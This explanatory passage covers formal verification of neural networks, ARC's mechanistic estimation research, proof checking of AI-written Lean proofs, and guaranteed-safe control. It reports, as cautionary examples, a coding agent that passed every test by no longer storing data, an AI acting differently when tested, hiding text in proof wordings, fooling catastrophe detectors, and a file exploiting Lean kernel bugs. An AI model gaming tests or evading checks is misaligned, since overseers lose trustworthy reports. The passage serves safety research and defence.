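Better methods carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. When x is between 0 and 2, h₁ is exactly 2x and h₂ is at least 2x − 2, so y is at most 2x − (2x − 2) = 2, which proves the owner's claim in one step. In larger networks, the bounds from such formulas are usually still too loose, so the program splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For the heater, even plain intervals prove the claim if the range of x is split at 1 and 1.5, giving upper bounds of 2, 3 and 3 for the three parts.

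The verification program α,β-CROWN combines linear formulas with this splitting into cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it finished ahead of 12 other programs.

### Exact answers

Every ReLU is either on or off. Fixing which units are on reduces the network to a linear formula, and finding that formula's highest value over a range is routine. An exact method could check every on-off pattern, but N units can have up to 2ᴺ patterns.

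In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact method that puts off deciding whether a unit is on or off until the calculation requires it, which lets it skip most of the on/off patterns. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. Some proofs took seconds, some took days, and some never finished.

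Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. One of these is 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the player must make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "A or B or not C". Anyone can turn such a puzzle into a question about a ReLU network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

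```
for each clause "A or B or not C":   u = max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C))
for each variable A:                 v = max(0, A) − max(0, 2A − 1)

y₁ = 1 − (the sum of every u)
y₂ = the sum of every v
```

If the variables are all 0 or 1, u is 0 when its clause holds and 1 when it fails. For inputs between 0 and 1, v is 0 only if its variable is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution precisely when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A program that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

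This describes the hardest cases, and many useful cases are easier. The competition included 100 networks made from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN got all of them right. It and two other programs also settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

For each question in the competition, a program has a limited time to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. The regular part of the contest had 3,373 questions and included only groups of questions that at least half of the contestants voted for. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of these questions, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to another 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8.

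The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 regular groups of questions. A year later there were eleven teams and 24 groups, including these:

| Networks | Weights in each | Property to prove | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows fixed rules over a range of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
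| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a small region of inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. Some of those questions concern a change to a single pixel. The transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, although the people who set the questions limited these networks to two or three layers. They also removed the images that a basic version of the method could handle, so the 123 successes were all on fairly hard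 cases. Still, language models are transformers too, and by 2021 the largest had more than a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16.

The verification programs also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers, and one of α,β-CROWN's, as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody found a counterexample, but this is weak evidence that the proofs were correct, because the people who set the questions had already removed the images for which they could find one. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest.

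A proof checker would settle such doubts. The competition doesn't yet require machine-checkable proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. For now, anyone relying on a result must trust a large verification program.

Many of the methods also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds its numbers and may add them in a different order on different hardware. This can change a result that is very close to the limit. Jon Bentley's proof of binary search also treated the computer's arithmetic as exact.

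### "The label stays the same" and "does not deceive"

Most of the properties in the competition say roughly that a small change to the input doesn't change the answer. For a photograph x that the network labels "cat", this is easy to write exactly:

```
for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from x by at most ε,
and for every label k other than "cat":

    score("cat", x′) > score(k, x′)
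```

Everything in the formula is a number that the network receives or produces, so a program can calculate bounds on it.

"The model does not deceive its user" is harder to write as a formula. To deceive someone is to try to make her believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. A formula would therefore need exact expressions for what the model takes to be true, what it is trying to do and what the user will come to believe. The network's outputs are scores for the next word or piece of a word, and none of them represents any of these things. A formula could forbid a particular sentence, but the same sentence may be true in one conversation and a lie in another. Deception is one example of how hard it is to specify good behaviour exactly.

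The sentence classifiers show how far researchers have got with language. Some of them have to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. The researchers took such a question and produced variants with misspellings, changed words and paraphrases. They used a language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers, reduced to 30 for this contest, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The property to be proved is that a small classifier with 128 hidden units recognises every point in the box as the same kind of question.

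α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662, though a counterexample is only a point in the box and may not match any real sentence. The proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase might fall outside the box. Even a chatbot that always recognised the question could still answer it dishonestly.

The formula about cats is also limited, since it covers only one photograph and others almost identical to it. Researchers therefore check many photographs and report a percentage. One network, trained to be easy to verify, labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the 10,000, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and that tiny changes to the image would not alter it. The network's performance on new photographs still has to be estimated statistically, and it depends on how closely they resemble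 the test images.

### How an explanation shortens a proof

α,β-CROWN doesn't use any explanation of what a network's parts are for. Jason Gross and colleagues thought that an explanation might make proofs shorter, and tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied very small transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a list, and tried to prove that the accuracy was at least some figure.

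A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose each list has four numbers between 0 and 63. The obvious proof runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, of which there are about 16.8 million. Now suppose researchers find that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. "Attention" means that the network takes a weighted average over the list, and each number t gets a weight proportional to e^a(t), where a(t) is a score the network computes for t. If the score rises by at least 5 at every step from t to t + 1, the largest number in any list gets at least this share of the weight:

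```
1 / (1 + 3·e⁻⁵) ≈ 98%
```

Checking the scores takes 63 subtractions. The proof then has to show that the network answers correctly even if the other 2% of the weight falls on the worst possible numbers. It can do this with a table of how strongly each of the 64 numbers pushes the network towards each of the 64 answers. This is far less work than running the network on 16.8 million lists.

A bad explanation leads to a weak theorem rather than a false one, because the proof checks every claim it uses. If the score rose by only 0.1 at some step, the guaranteed share would be about 27%, which probably wouldn't be enough to prove anything useful about the answer. The proof therefore tests the explanation, since a better explanation gives a shorter proof and a proved accuracy closer to the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two later papers that use the same approach,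 recommends it for grading explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network better leads to shorter proofs. But their transformers had only one attention layer and none of the large blocks of neurons that language models contain. They could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies, and they acknowledged that the proofs hadn't taught them anything fundamentally new.

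The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues called compounding structureless errors. Every explanation leaves something out. Suppose one leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which would shift the score by 1. If the directions are effectively random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is only about 0.1. In a deep network, the worst-case allowance at one layer also feeds into the next, much as the interval bounds did for the heater. Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might give up worst-case guarantees and aim for guarantees about the typical case.

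### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center had already chosen this weaker target. It aims to estimate what a network will do from the network's structure, without proving the estimate correct or relying on samples of the network's behaviour. Samples are least reliable when a model might behave differently in tests than in use.

In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu named the basic rule the presumption of independence. Under this rule, an estimator treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related. In the example of the 100 small effects, this would justify an estimate of 0.1 instead of 1.

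In the essay *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC explains the rule by asking what share of the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.

Suppose somebody checks 100 of the numbers and finds that 60 have an even count. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 60%, because it assumes that the other billion numbers resemble these. ARC's method starts from 50%, since there is no obvious reason for even counts to be more common than odd ones. It also presumes that the count for one number is no guide to the count for another. The 100 checks therefore change the estimate only for those 100 numbers:

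```
numbers with an even count ≈ 60 + (2³⁰ − 100) / 2

share ≈ 50% + 10 / 2³⁰ ≈ 50.000001%
```

The estimate could have been badly wrong, because nobody had to prove either presumption before using it, but it works very well here. Mathematicians have long known that the share approaches 50% as the range gets larger. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that among the first N numbers, the lead of one kind over the other grows hardly faster than √N, which is about the lead that coin flips would give. This is weaker than full independence, but it is enough to justify the estimate.

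ARC expects that whenever the presumption fails, there is a reason for the failure, and that giving the estimator this reason as advice would improve its answer. This expectation is based on what ARC calls the No-Coincidence Principle, the idea that striking patterns always have a structural explanation. The principle is a conjecture, and the case for applying it to neural networks rests mostly on examples from mathematics.

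### Matching random samples

Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, turned this into a more definite goal. Suppose someone wants to know a network's average output. The standard method is to run it on N random inputs and take the average, which gives an expected squared error of the output's variance divided by N. The Matching Sampling Principle holds that for every type of network there is an estimator that does at least as well. Given the weights, a tolerance ε and an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves, this estimator would:

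- take roughly no more time than running the network 1/ε² times
- have a squared error no larger, on average, than 1/ε² random samples would give
- be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

The first version of the principle had a loophole, since the explanation could just contain the right answer. Neyman and colleagues therefore require the estimator to answer questions chosen at random from a large set, all about the same network. An explanation of limited length can't list all the answers, so it has to describe something that helps with most of them.

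One example is a circuit that reads 100 binary digits and outputs 1 for 49% of all inputs. With no further information, the estimator would give 50%. Detecting the difference by random sampling takes about 10,000 runs. But if the estimator is given an explanation that only the first ten digits affect the output, it can run all 1,024 combinations of those digits and get the exact answer.

Structure helps most with rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but only about three million are needed to estimate the three conditions separately. If the conditions are not independent, because one unusual request could bring about all three, the true chance might be one in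 a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

Neyman and colleagues expect that the explanation could be as long as the weights and just as hard for people to read, because only the estimator will use it. The goal of early Friendly AI work and most interpretability research was for a person to understand the system. If ARC succeeds, people might know the chance of a catastrophe and still understand the network little better than before.

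The principle's weak point is the word "mechanistic". Neyman and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of it, and the *Mike's-Eye View* warns readers that they won't fully grasp the concept by the end of the essay. The nearest thing to a definition is a rule never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This gap matters because ordinary random sampling already meets the principle's first two conditions, so without the third, that the estimator be mechanistic, the principle would be true but useless. Nobody can prove or refute the principle as it stands, but researchers can still compare a particular estimator with sampling.

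### An estimator for random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, built such an estimator and proved that it works. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Theirs had random, untrained weights. The estimator takes a particular network's weights and calculates the network's average output when the inputs follow a bell curve, without running it on any input.

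The heater shows the first step. Suppose x now follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where a negative x means that the room is too warm. Standard formulas give the average of each ReLU:

```
average of h₁ = 0.798
average of h₂ = 0.167
average of y  = 0.798 − 0.167 = 0.631
```

The average power is 0.631 kW, and nobody had to try a single temperature.

The next layer is harder because y doesn't follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues describe the values at each layer with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how widely the values spread and how they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the values depart from a bell curve. The estimator keeps all the cumulants up to a chosen order, assumes most of the rest are negligible,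 and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Interval bounds are also calculated layer by layer, but they have to cover every possible case instead of describing the typical one as cumulants do.

In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small, unrelated contributions. Such sums come close to a bell curve, so a few orders of cumulants are enough to approximate their distribution. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, sampling needs more computation than their best method by a factor proportional to the width. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial, which can only approximate a ReLU-like unit, but the experiments used real ReLUs. With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight hidden layers,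 the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

They also tested rare events by estimating how often a unit near the end of the network would exceed a high threshold. When there is enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. The estimator's typical error was under 30% even for events 100 times rarer than that.

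These results are impressive for a method that never observes the network's behaviour. However, they count only arithmetic operations, and the current software spends most of its running time on other steps. The theorem concerns the average error over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about any one network. A network designed to mislead the estimator could be an exception.

### From random networks to trained ones

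A random network has learned nothing, so it contains no goal or hidden behaviour to find. Training selects weights for what they do together, which creates the kind of relationship between weights that the estimator assumes is absent. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as training went on.

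In 2025 Neyman and colleagues reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training sets only the final layer of weights. Deeper trained networks remain unsolved. ARC has launched a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000 to improve its estimators, but the contest also starts with random networks. Its co-organiser, AIcrowd, notes that existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls the problem of trained networks "remarkably hard".

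There may even be no general way to find the structure in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Training might never do this to a network, but nobody can rule it out. ARC therefore wants to record the structure while training creates it. The *Mike's-Eye View* describes a plan along these lines:

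1. Watch the training process and note each new piece of structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn these notes into an explanation that the estimator can use.
3. Describe the inputs that the model will meet in real use.
4. Estimate the chance that the model will do something catastrophic.
5. Train the model to make this estimate very small.

Neyman and colleagues hope that finding the explanation would take no more computation than training the model. That would at most double the total computation, which they consider well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

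Most of the plan doesn't exist yet. According to the essay, ARC lacks even one non-trivial example of the first two steps that it fully understands, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The third step is somewhat easier. Only real data can show how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, and ARC is willing to use ordinary samples here because the outside world, unlike the model's weights, hasn't been through training that might make it look safe.

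For the fourth step, someone has to define a catastrophe precisely enough for a computer to recognise one. Neyman and colleagues suggest a detector made of AI models that investigate each output, but a more intelligent model might fool it. ARC wants to catch such cases by flagging any output that looks safe for an unusual reason. The essay's author can't explain how this would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC could.

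The fifth step makes the others harder. Gradient descent can lower the estimate by making the model safer or by finding weights for which the estimate is wrong. An estimator that is accurate for most networks may therefore fail on the networks this training produces.

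## Checking what an AI produces instead of the AI

ARC wants to estimate how often an AI will do something catastrophic, which requires knowing a great deal about its weights. But someone who needs only one correct answer can often check the answer without examining the AI. For example, a person can confirm by hand that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if the factors came from a network that nobody understands. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes longer than multiplying them, and the difference is enormous for numbers with hundreds of digits.

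Proofs are also harder to find than to check. A mathematician or an AI may have to search through a vast number of possible arguments to find one, while a proof checker only has to test each step of the finished proof against fixed rules. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model used to find proofs as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates", whose output is judged by a rigorous checker that isn't an AI. A bad candidate then wastes only time and computing power.

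### A program that comes with its proof

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula applied this idea to software from strangers. A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as letting programs read only certain parts of memory. Anyone who wants to run a program there sends it with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The owner doesn't have to know who wrote it. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the computer rejects it because the proof no longer fits, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

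A short program that divides one whole number by another shows what such a proof contains:

```
code (for a ≥ 0 and b > 0):
    q = 0
    r = a
    while r >= b:
        r = r - b
        q = q + 1

specification:   a = q·b + r   and   0 ≤ r < b     at the end
certificate:     a = q·b + r   and   r ≥ 0         before and after every pass
```

For 17 divided by 5, the program gives q = 3 and a remainder of r = 2. The certificate is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. A checker has to confirm three things about it:

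1. It is true at the start, because a = 0·b + a and a is not negative.
2. Each pass keeps it true. The new values give (q + 1)·b + (r − b), which equals q·b + r, and the loop subtracts b only when r is at least b.
3. When the loop stops, r is less than b. Together with the invariant, this is the specification.

The loop must stop because r gets smaller on every pass. This proof covers every permitted a and b, and checking it takes only a little algebra. Finding the invariant for a longer program can be much harder. An AI might try thousands of candidates, but a wrong one would fail at one of the three steps.

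The checker can't detect a mistake in the specification, though. Suppose somebody leaves out the condition that r is less than b. A program that sets q to 0 and r to a would then have a valid proof that it meets the specification, even though it would give 17 divided by 5 as 0 with a remainder of 17.

### Seventeen million lines

The most striking use of this method so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The problem had been open since 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reported that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper setting out the argument. The proof existed only as 17 million lines of Lean source code. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

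Nobody had to read the proof. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had reported that the code compiled without errors.

People did have to trust the statement of the theorem. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

```
for every complex number s:
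    if    zeta(s) = 0,
          s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …,
          and s is not 1,
    then  the real part of s is 1/2
```

A number theorist can compare this statement with a textbook in a minute. The statement also depends on Mathlib's definitions, especially its definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published the definition and the statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have written them to suit Claude's proof. They had also used the same theory to prove a classical theorem about prime numbers, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been faulty. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.

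Trusting the proof also meant trusting the software that checked it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the programs that accepted the proof, which fills about 62 gigabytes when exported in full. One checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on a large computer, and another, con-leche, took just over three. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere with them.

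Claude's reasoning and motives didn't matter, and neither did Alpöge's reputation. To deceive everyone, Claude would have had to get a false theorem past several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that a checked proof doesn't become less reliable as it gets longer.

### Who checks the checker?

A false theorem did get through four months earlier, in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof, accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the file exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda did check that part but missed a different error, and whoever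 or whatever constructed the file had put an expression in that part that only the old nanoda would accept. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the bug report.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson complained that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one had missed. Such cases emerged within days, when de Moura reported that a search with a specialised AI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. However, a second checker adds much less protection than the first if an AI can look for bugs in both.

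Lean's developers responded with checkers that have proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof, under close supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. Con-leche later helped certify Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That certification did not depend on Claude's work alone, because Lean's official kernel, which people wrote, had checked the proof about con-leche, and nanoda accepted the Riemann proof separately. A bug in the compiler could still make con-leche run incorrectly, so Breitner had AI translate it into a second programming language and prove that the translation follows the same method.

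In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. That is reassuring about those agents, but anyone who relies on a checker because they don't trust the AI should assume that a future agent will try.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case, because experts had already agreed on a short formal statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, shows how a short statement can go wrong. Its example defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false.

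This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass the check. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

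Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the AI company Axiom has produced a checked proof of it. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. An AI generated them, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, presumably because a mistake in the list would usually have made the statement false.

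AI has reduced the work of writing a formal proof faster than it has made the statement being proved easy to check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

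### Software with proofs

The same has begun to happen with software. People took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Another group used Claude agents to verify the operating-system kernel xv6. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that this proof is 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a system similar to Lean, and that people can mostly ignore the proofs once Rocq has accepted them.

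How well AI does depends on how much of the job it has to do:

- **Missing hints.** DafnyBench gives a model a program and its specification and asks for hints such as the loop invariant above. The best score has risen from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in a later test, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports. *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7%.
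- **The whole job.** In *VeriContest* (2026), which uses problems from programming competitions, the strongest model wrote correct code 98% of the time. It wrote a correct specification 57% of the time and a proof 14% of the time, and managed all three on only 7% of the problems.
- **Designs of real systems.** In November, GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of the 70 properties in *TLAPS-Bench* (2026).

An AI can score low on a test because the test itself contains errors. CLEVER is a set of 161 programming exercises, each with a reference specification written by experts. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had AI agents work through it and concluded that 80 of the specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed every finding and agreed, which means that experts got about half of the specifications wrong even for short exercises of a kind that programmers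 have set for years. On the problems with sound specifications, the best agents completed the whole task up to 96% of the time.

High verification rates can also mislead. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another group's method for writing programs with proofs and tried it on simple Python exercises. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no statement of what their output should be, so the verifier had proved little more than that they would finish and meet some basic technical conditions. Vempaty and colleagues blame how people report such results, since the original method never asked for those statements. Their own system requires each proof to refer to a separate specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. In one of their illustrations, a program should return the largest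 number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

### A bug on the second call

A true theorem about real software can cover less than it seems to, as with the 123 libraries. Writing specifications for all of them would have taken a long time, so Anthropic and Theorem used existing test programs called "fuzz harnesses", which feed random data to a library to try to crash it. Claude had to prove that no harness would crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs.

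A harness usually calls the library in one fixed order. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, constructed a small library to show what this can miss. It opens a block of data, copies out as many bytes as the caller asks for, and closes it again. Before copying, it should limit the request to the bytes that remain, but by mistake it limits the request to the size of the whole block:

```
block of 64 bytes

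first read,  40 bytes:   copies bytes 1 to 40      correct
second read, 40 bytes:   copies bytes 41 to 80     16 bytes too many
```

The proof that the harness never crashes is correct because the harness reads only once, but any program that reads twice may get 16 bytes of somebody else's data. Lim and colleagues want to replace such harnesses with ones that allow every legal sequence of calls, although they expect the proofs to be harder.

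A specification may also describe a program's result and leave out what else the program does. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build verified checkers for the answers of other programs, then planted faults to see which would go undetected. In one early version, a checker with the commands for reporting success and failure swapped still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. The specification covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. Philipp closed this gap. He also stops the agents from changing a specification once people have approved it, but points out that this protects a wrong specification just as much as a right one.

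Tests can also miss serious faults. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed every test.

The obvious fix is to add "and does nothing else" to the specification. This requires listing everything else the program could do, such as writing files, sending messages or taking longer when a password is nearly right. Engineers can do this fairly well for a program on one computer. It is far harder when the program has physical effects, because the proof then needs a mathematical description of the world outside the computer.

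### Work that nobody can check

For much of what people want from AI, there is no statement to prove. If a patient asks an AI whether to have an operation, a program can check that the AI added up the risks correctly and that a recommended dose is below the legal limit. But it can't check that the advice was good, because that depends on what the patient cares about and on facts nobody has written down. If an AI negotiates a contract, its client can verify that the price is within budget but not that a better deal was impossible. An AI that chooses which of ten experiments a laboratory should run may choose badly every time, even though each experiment is sound.

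A correct output can also be harmful. Most specifications allow many different programs, and an AI with a bad goal could choose whichever suits it. Long proofs also leave a lot of room for choice. If each line of a 17-million-line proof had just two equally valid wordings, the choices could encode about 2 megabytes of hidden text. Mathematicians who only want to know whether a theorem is true can avoid this by discarding the proof and keeping the checker's yes or no, but a company that asks for a program has to keep the program.

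A checker also can't show why an answer is missing. When an AI reports that it couldn't find a proof, the statement may be false, the proof may be too hard to find, or the AI may not have tried.

### Giving dangerous AI only checkable work

A company could accept all these limits and use its most dangerous models only for tasks with checkable answers. It would keep such a model on an isolated computer and release only results that passed a checker. The model could still prove theorems, find bugs and write secure software, which might be very valuable. Nobody would need to know the model's goals. Small risks wouldn't build up as they do when an AI rewrites itself, because every result would have to pass the same test.

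This is a good way to use an AI that people don't trust, and the Riemann proof shows that it can work on problems no human has solved. But an output that is easy to check can still be harmful. A method of breaking into a computer is easy to check, since it either works or doesn't, and the false disproof of Collatz was in effect an attack on Lean. People would also still have to decide which questions to ask and write the specifications, and the audit of CLEVER suggests that they often get even simple specifications wrong. Giving that job to the same AI would save time, but the results would then depend on its judgement again.

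The larger problem is that the restriction excludes most of what companies sell. Their customers want advice, conversation and agents that carry out long tasks, and the companies themselves want help with research. A company that checked a model's proofs would learn nothing from them about whether to take the model's advice. The restriction would work best where the aim is easy to state and the benefit is large, as in making widely used software harder to attack. People could accept Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing anything about its motives, but if Anthropic asks Claude which safety experiment to run next, a proof checker can't verify the answer.

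## Proving limits on the AI's surroundings

The value of a safety experiment depends on what it changes outside the computer. To prove anything about such effects, somebody first has to describe the relevant part of the world in mathematics. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of safety methods built on descriptions of this kind. Each method has three parts:

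- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states exactly which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

In the classical plan, Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted proofs about what an AI would try to do. Dalrymple and colleagues instead want proofs about the effects of its actions, which don't require knowing its aims.

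### A tank that must not overheat

As an invented example, suppose a factory lets a neural network run the heater of a chemical tank. Once a minute, the network proposes a power of between 0 and 10 kilowatts. A short program, the gate, decides whether the proposal goes through. T is the tank's temperature in °C and u is the proposed power:

```
world model
    heater at u kW:       T_next = T + 0.5·u + d
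    emergency cooling:    T_next = T − 3 + d
    d, the effect of everything else, is between −2 and +1
    the thermometer reading m is within 0.5 of T

specification
    T ≤ 80 at the end of every minute

gate
    allow u only if (m + 0.5) + 0.5·u + 1 ≤ 80
    otherwise switch to emergency cooling
```

If the thermometer reads 76 and the network proposes 8 kW, the gate calculates the worst case, 76.5 + 4 + 1 = 81.5, and rejects the proposal. It would allow 4 kW, because the tank could then reach at most 79.5.

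The proof starts with any minute when the tank is at 80 or below. If the gate allows the proposal, it has calculated that the next temperature will also be 80 or below. If the gate refuses, emergency cooling leaves the tank at no more than 80 − 3 + 1 = 78. Either way, the tank is still at 80 or below, so the same reasoning applies to every later minute.

The world model only needs a range that always contains d, not its exact value. Such a model is imprecise, but everything it implies is true. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, calls this "sound overapproximation" in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

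The proof also doesn't depend on the network's weights. Even if the network had billions of them, or a hidden goal of boiling the tank, the temperature would stay within the limit. The gate only has to check one number, whereas a program like α,β-CROWN has to calculate bounds on the network itself. The factory can also replace the network without changing the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as an economic advantage, since companies have to repeat their safety tests for every new model but could often reuse a world model and a specification.

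The guarantee is narrow, though. The network could still ruin every batch by keeping the tank too cold, and the proof doesn't cover the temperature halfway through a minute. The proof is also worthless if the network can reach the heater without going through the gate.

### When the world model is wrong

The factory's owner wants to know that nothing bad will happen, which takes more than the proof:

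```
proved:   if the world model is true, the specification holds
needed:   the world model is true
          if the specification holds, nothing bad happens
```

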